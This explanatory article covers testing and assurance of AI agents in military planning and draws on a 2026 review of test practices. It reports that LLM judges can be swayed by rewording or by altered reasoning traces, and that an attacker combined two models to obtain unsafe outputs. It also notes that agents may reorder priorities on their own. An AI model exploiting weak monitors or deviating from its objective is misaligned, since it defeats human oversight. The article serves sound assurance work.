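An agent may take 50 steps to produce one plan. If each step is correct 99% of the time, errors are independent, and any error ruins the plan, the chance of success is:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%

To succeed in 90% of tasks, the agent would need to get about 99.8% of steps right. If it corrected half of its errors in time, its success rate would rise from 61% to about 78%.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, because a misread map at step 3 can affect every later step. An agent with 99% accuracy per step could therefore succeed in anywhere from 50% to 99% of 50-step tasks. The rate is 50% if no task contains more than one error, and 99% if all the errors fall in the same 1% of tasks. Testers have to run whole tasks to find the actual rate.

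Small samples of steps are especially uninformative about how often an agent completes whole tasks. If an agent gets 99 of 100 sampled steps right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy per step runs from about 94.6% to almost 100%. For a task that requires 50 independent steps to be right, the success rate could then be anywhere from about 6% to 99%. Testing 100 whole tasks instead would give a margin of error of at most about ten percentage points.

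The final plan can also look acceptable after a dangerous sequence of steps. For example, the agent might have sent an order to a patrol by mistake and then cancelled it. Testers therefore need to record and check each action. People can check a few runs themselves, but for thousands they may need another language model as a judge. Richard and colleagues cite evidence that such judges can change their verdict when testers reword the instructions without changing the meaning. In another study, altering an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions the same raised judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues conclude that model-based judges suit exploration better than certification.

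### How memory changes the system under test

An agent that keeps notes can behave differently over time even if nobody updates its software. For example, it might guess that a village is friendly, record this without marking it as a guess, and later treat it as a fact when planning. The usual rules for retesting after an update do not apply because the version number has not changed.

Memory also makes trials dependent. If testers run 100 scenarios in a row without clearing the agent's memory, the agent may carry a lesson or a mistake from the first scenario into the rest. Restoring the same saved memory before each run prevents this, but the results then apply only to that memory. Testers can treat memory as another test factor and compare an empty memory with copies saved after a week and a month of use.

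Richard and colleagues also suggest keeping a frozen copy of the approved system, including its original memory, and periodically giving it the same inputs as the system in the field. Growing differences between their outputs would show that the memory has changed the agent's behaviour. People would still need to judge which outputs were better, because some of what the agent has learned may be useful.

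### The 2026 review of military test practices

Richard and colleagues examined the 240 test practices they had collected and asked what each one assumes about the system. They identified eight assumptions, and argue that agents weaken all of them:

| Assumption | How agents weaken it |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample each class | The agent makes up new sequences of actions |
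| Testers can specify the inputs | The agent chooses which sources to consult |
| The connected tools and systems stay the same | New tools and agents can join after approval |
| Repeated trials are independent and come from a stable process | Each step affects the next, and memory links runs |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Memory changes behaviour without a new version |
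| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders priorities as events unfold |
| Tests of the parts predict how the whole will behave | Agents give one another instructions in ordinary language |
| An operator can supervise the system | Speed and complexity leave less time to understand and intervene |

One of their examples shows why the first assumption fails. An agent proposes moving two units, a maintenance unit and a unit that is protecting the main force an hour before an attack. A conventional test plan might put both moves in the class "reassign a unit" and sample only one, although the second move could be disastrous.

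For the seventh assumption, the paper cites an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models, though each model alone complied less than 3% of the time. The attacker chose the combination deliberately, so the result does not predict how often a military system would fail, but it shows that testing two models separately can miss a serious weakness.

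The review concludes that public evidence does not support broad claims about how an agent system will behave. It proposes ten narrower claims that testers might support as methods mature. Three concern what the system may do:

- The agent is fit for a specified role in specified conditions.
- Testers can recognise an unsafe plan even if the final answer looks acceptable.
- Software checks high-consequence actions against fixed rules before they take effect.

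Three more concern change over time. Testers would have to distinguish a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation, find its cause, and correct the mistake everywhere the agent has stored it. The last four concern groups of agents. Testers would have to show how the group differs from its members, observe the messages between members, trace errors to their source, and detect behaviour that appears only in the group.

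The claim about fixed rules is probably the easiest to support. A conventional program can block every order that lacks an officer's approval, whichever model wrote it, much as a runtime monitor can enforce a minimum height. It cannot assess whether an approved order is wise. Engineers can test the program with ordinary software methods and keep using the results when the model changes, provided the agent has no other way to send orders.

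Richard and colleagues did not assess methods for showing that operators can supervise agents, because this requires experiments with people. This is a serious gap. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, so how carefully people can check them depends on the number of reviewers and the information they have.

The review did not test agents. Its conclusions come from published documents and about a dozen interviews, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. It excluded language models that answer a single question without keeping context, and it left decisions about acceptable risk to the authorities that field the systems.

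### Can operational testing be extended by iteration?

Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, are more optimistic about the existing process. They propose gradual operational testing, in which an agent would start with unclassified information, few permissions and tasks where mistakes do little harm, then move to more serious work. If testers saw worrying behaviour, they would send the system back to developmental testing. Agencies would also write down in advance what results they expect.

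Staged fielding limits the harm from early mistakes and produces data from real users and real tasks. It also suits agents better than a single test before fielding, because testers can look for the effects of memory and new tools at each stage. Richard and colleagues also recommend it and treat approval as a continuing decision, so the two proposals are partly compatible.

They differ mainly in how much confidence an existing test process can provide. A clean record at one stage supports a claim about the next only if the agent behaves the same way in both, and new permissions make new failures possible. Suppose the patrol-planning agent completes 299 independent tasks without a serious error while officers send every order themselves. Testers can then claim with 95% confidence that its serious-error rate in that role is below 1%. If the agent later sends orders directly, testers need new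 trials to estimate how often it sends one to the wrong unit, because the earlier tasks did not include that action.

Frequent updates make this difficult. At ten tasks a day, 299 tasks take about 30 days. The 2026 US strategy sets a 30-day limit for fielding a new commercial model, so testers could complete only one such stage before the model is fielded.
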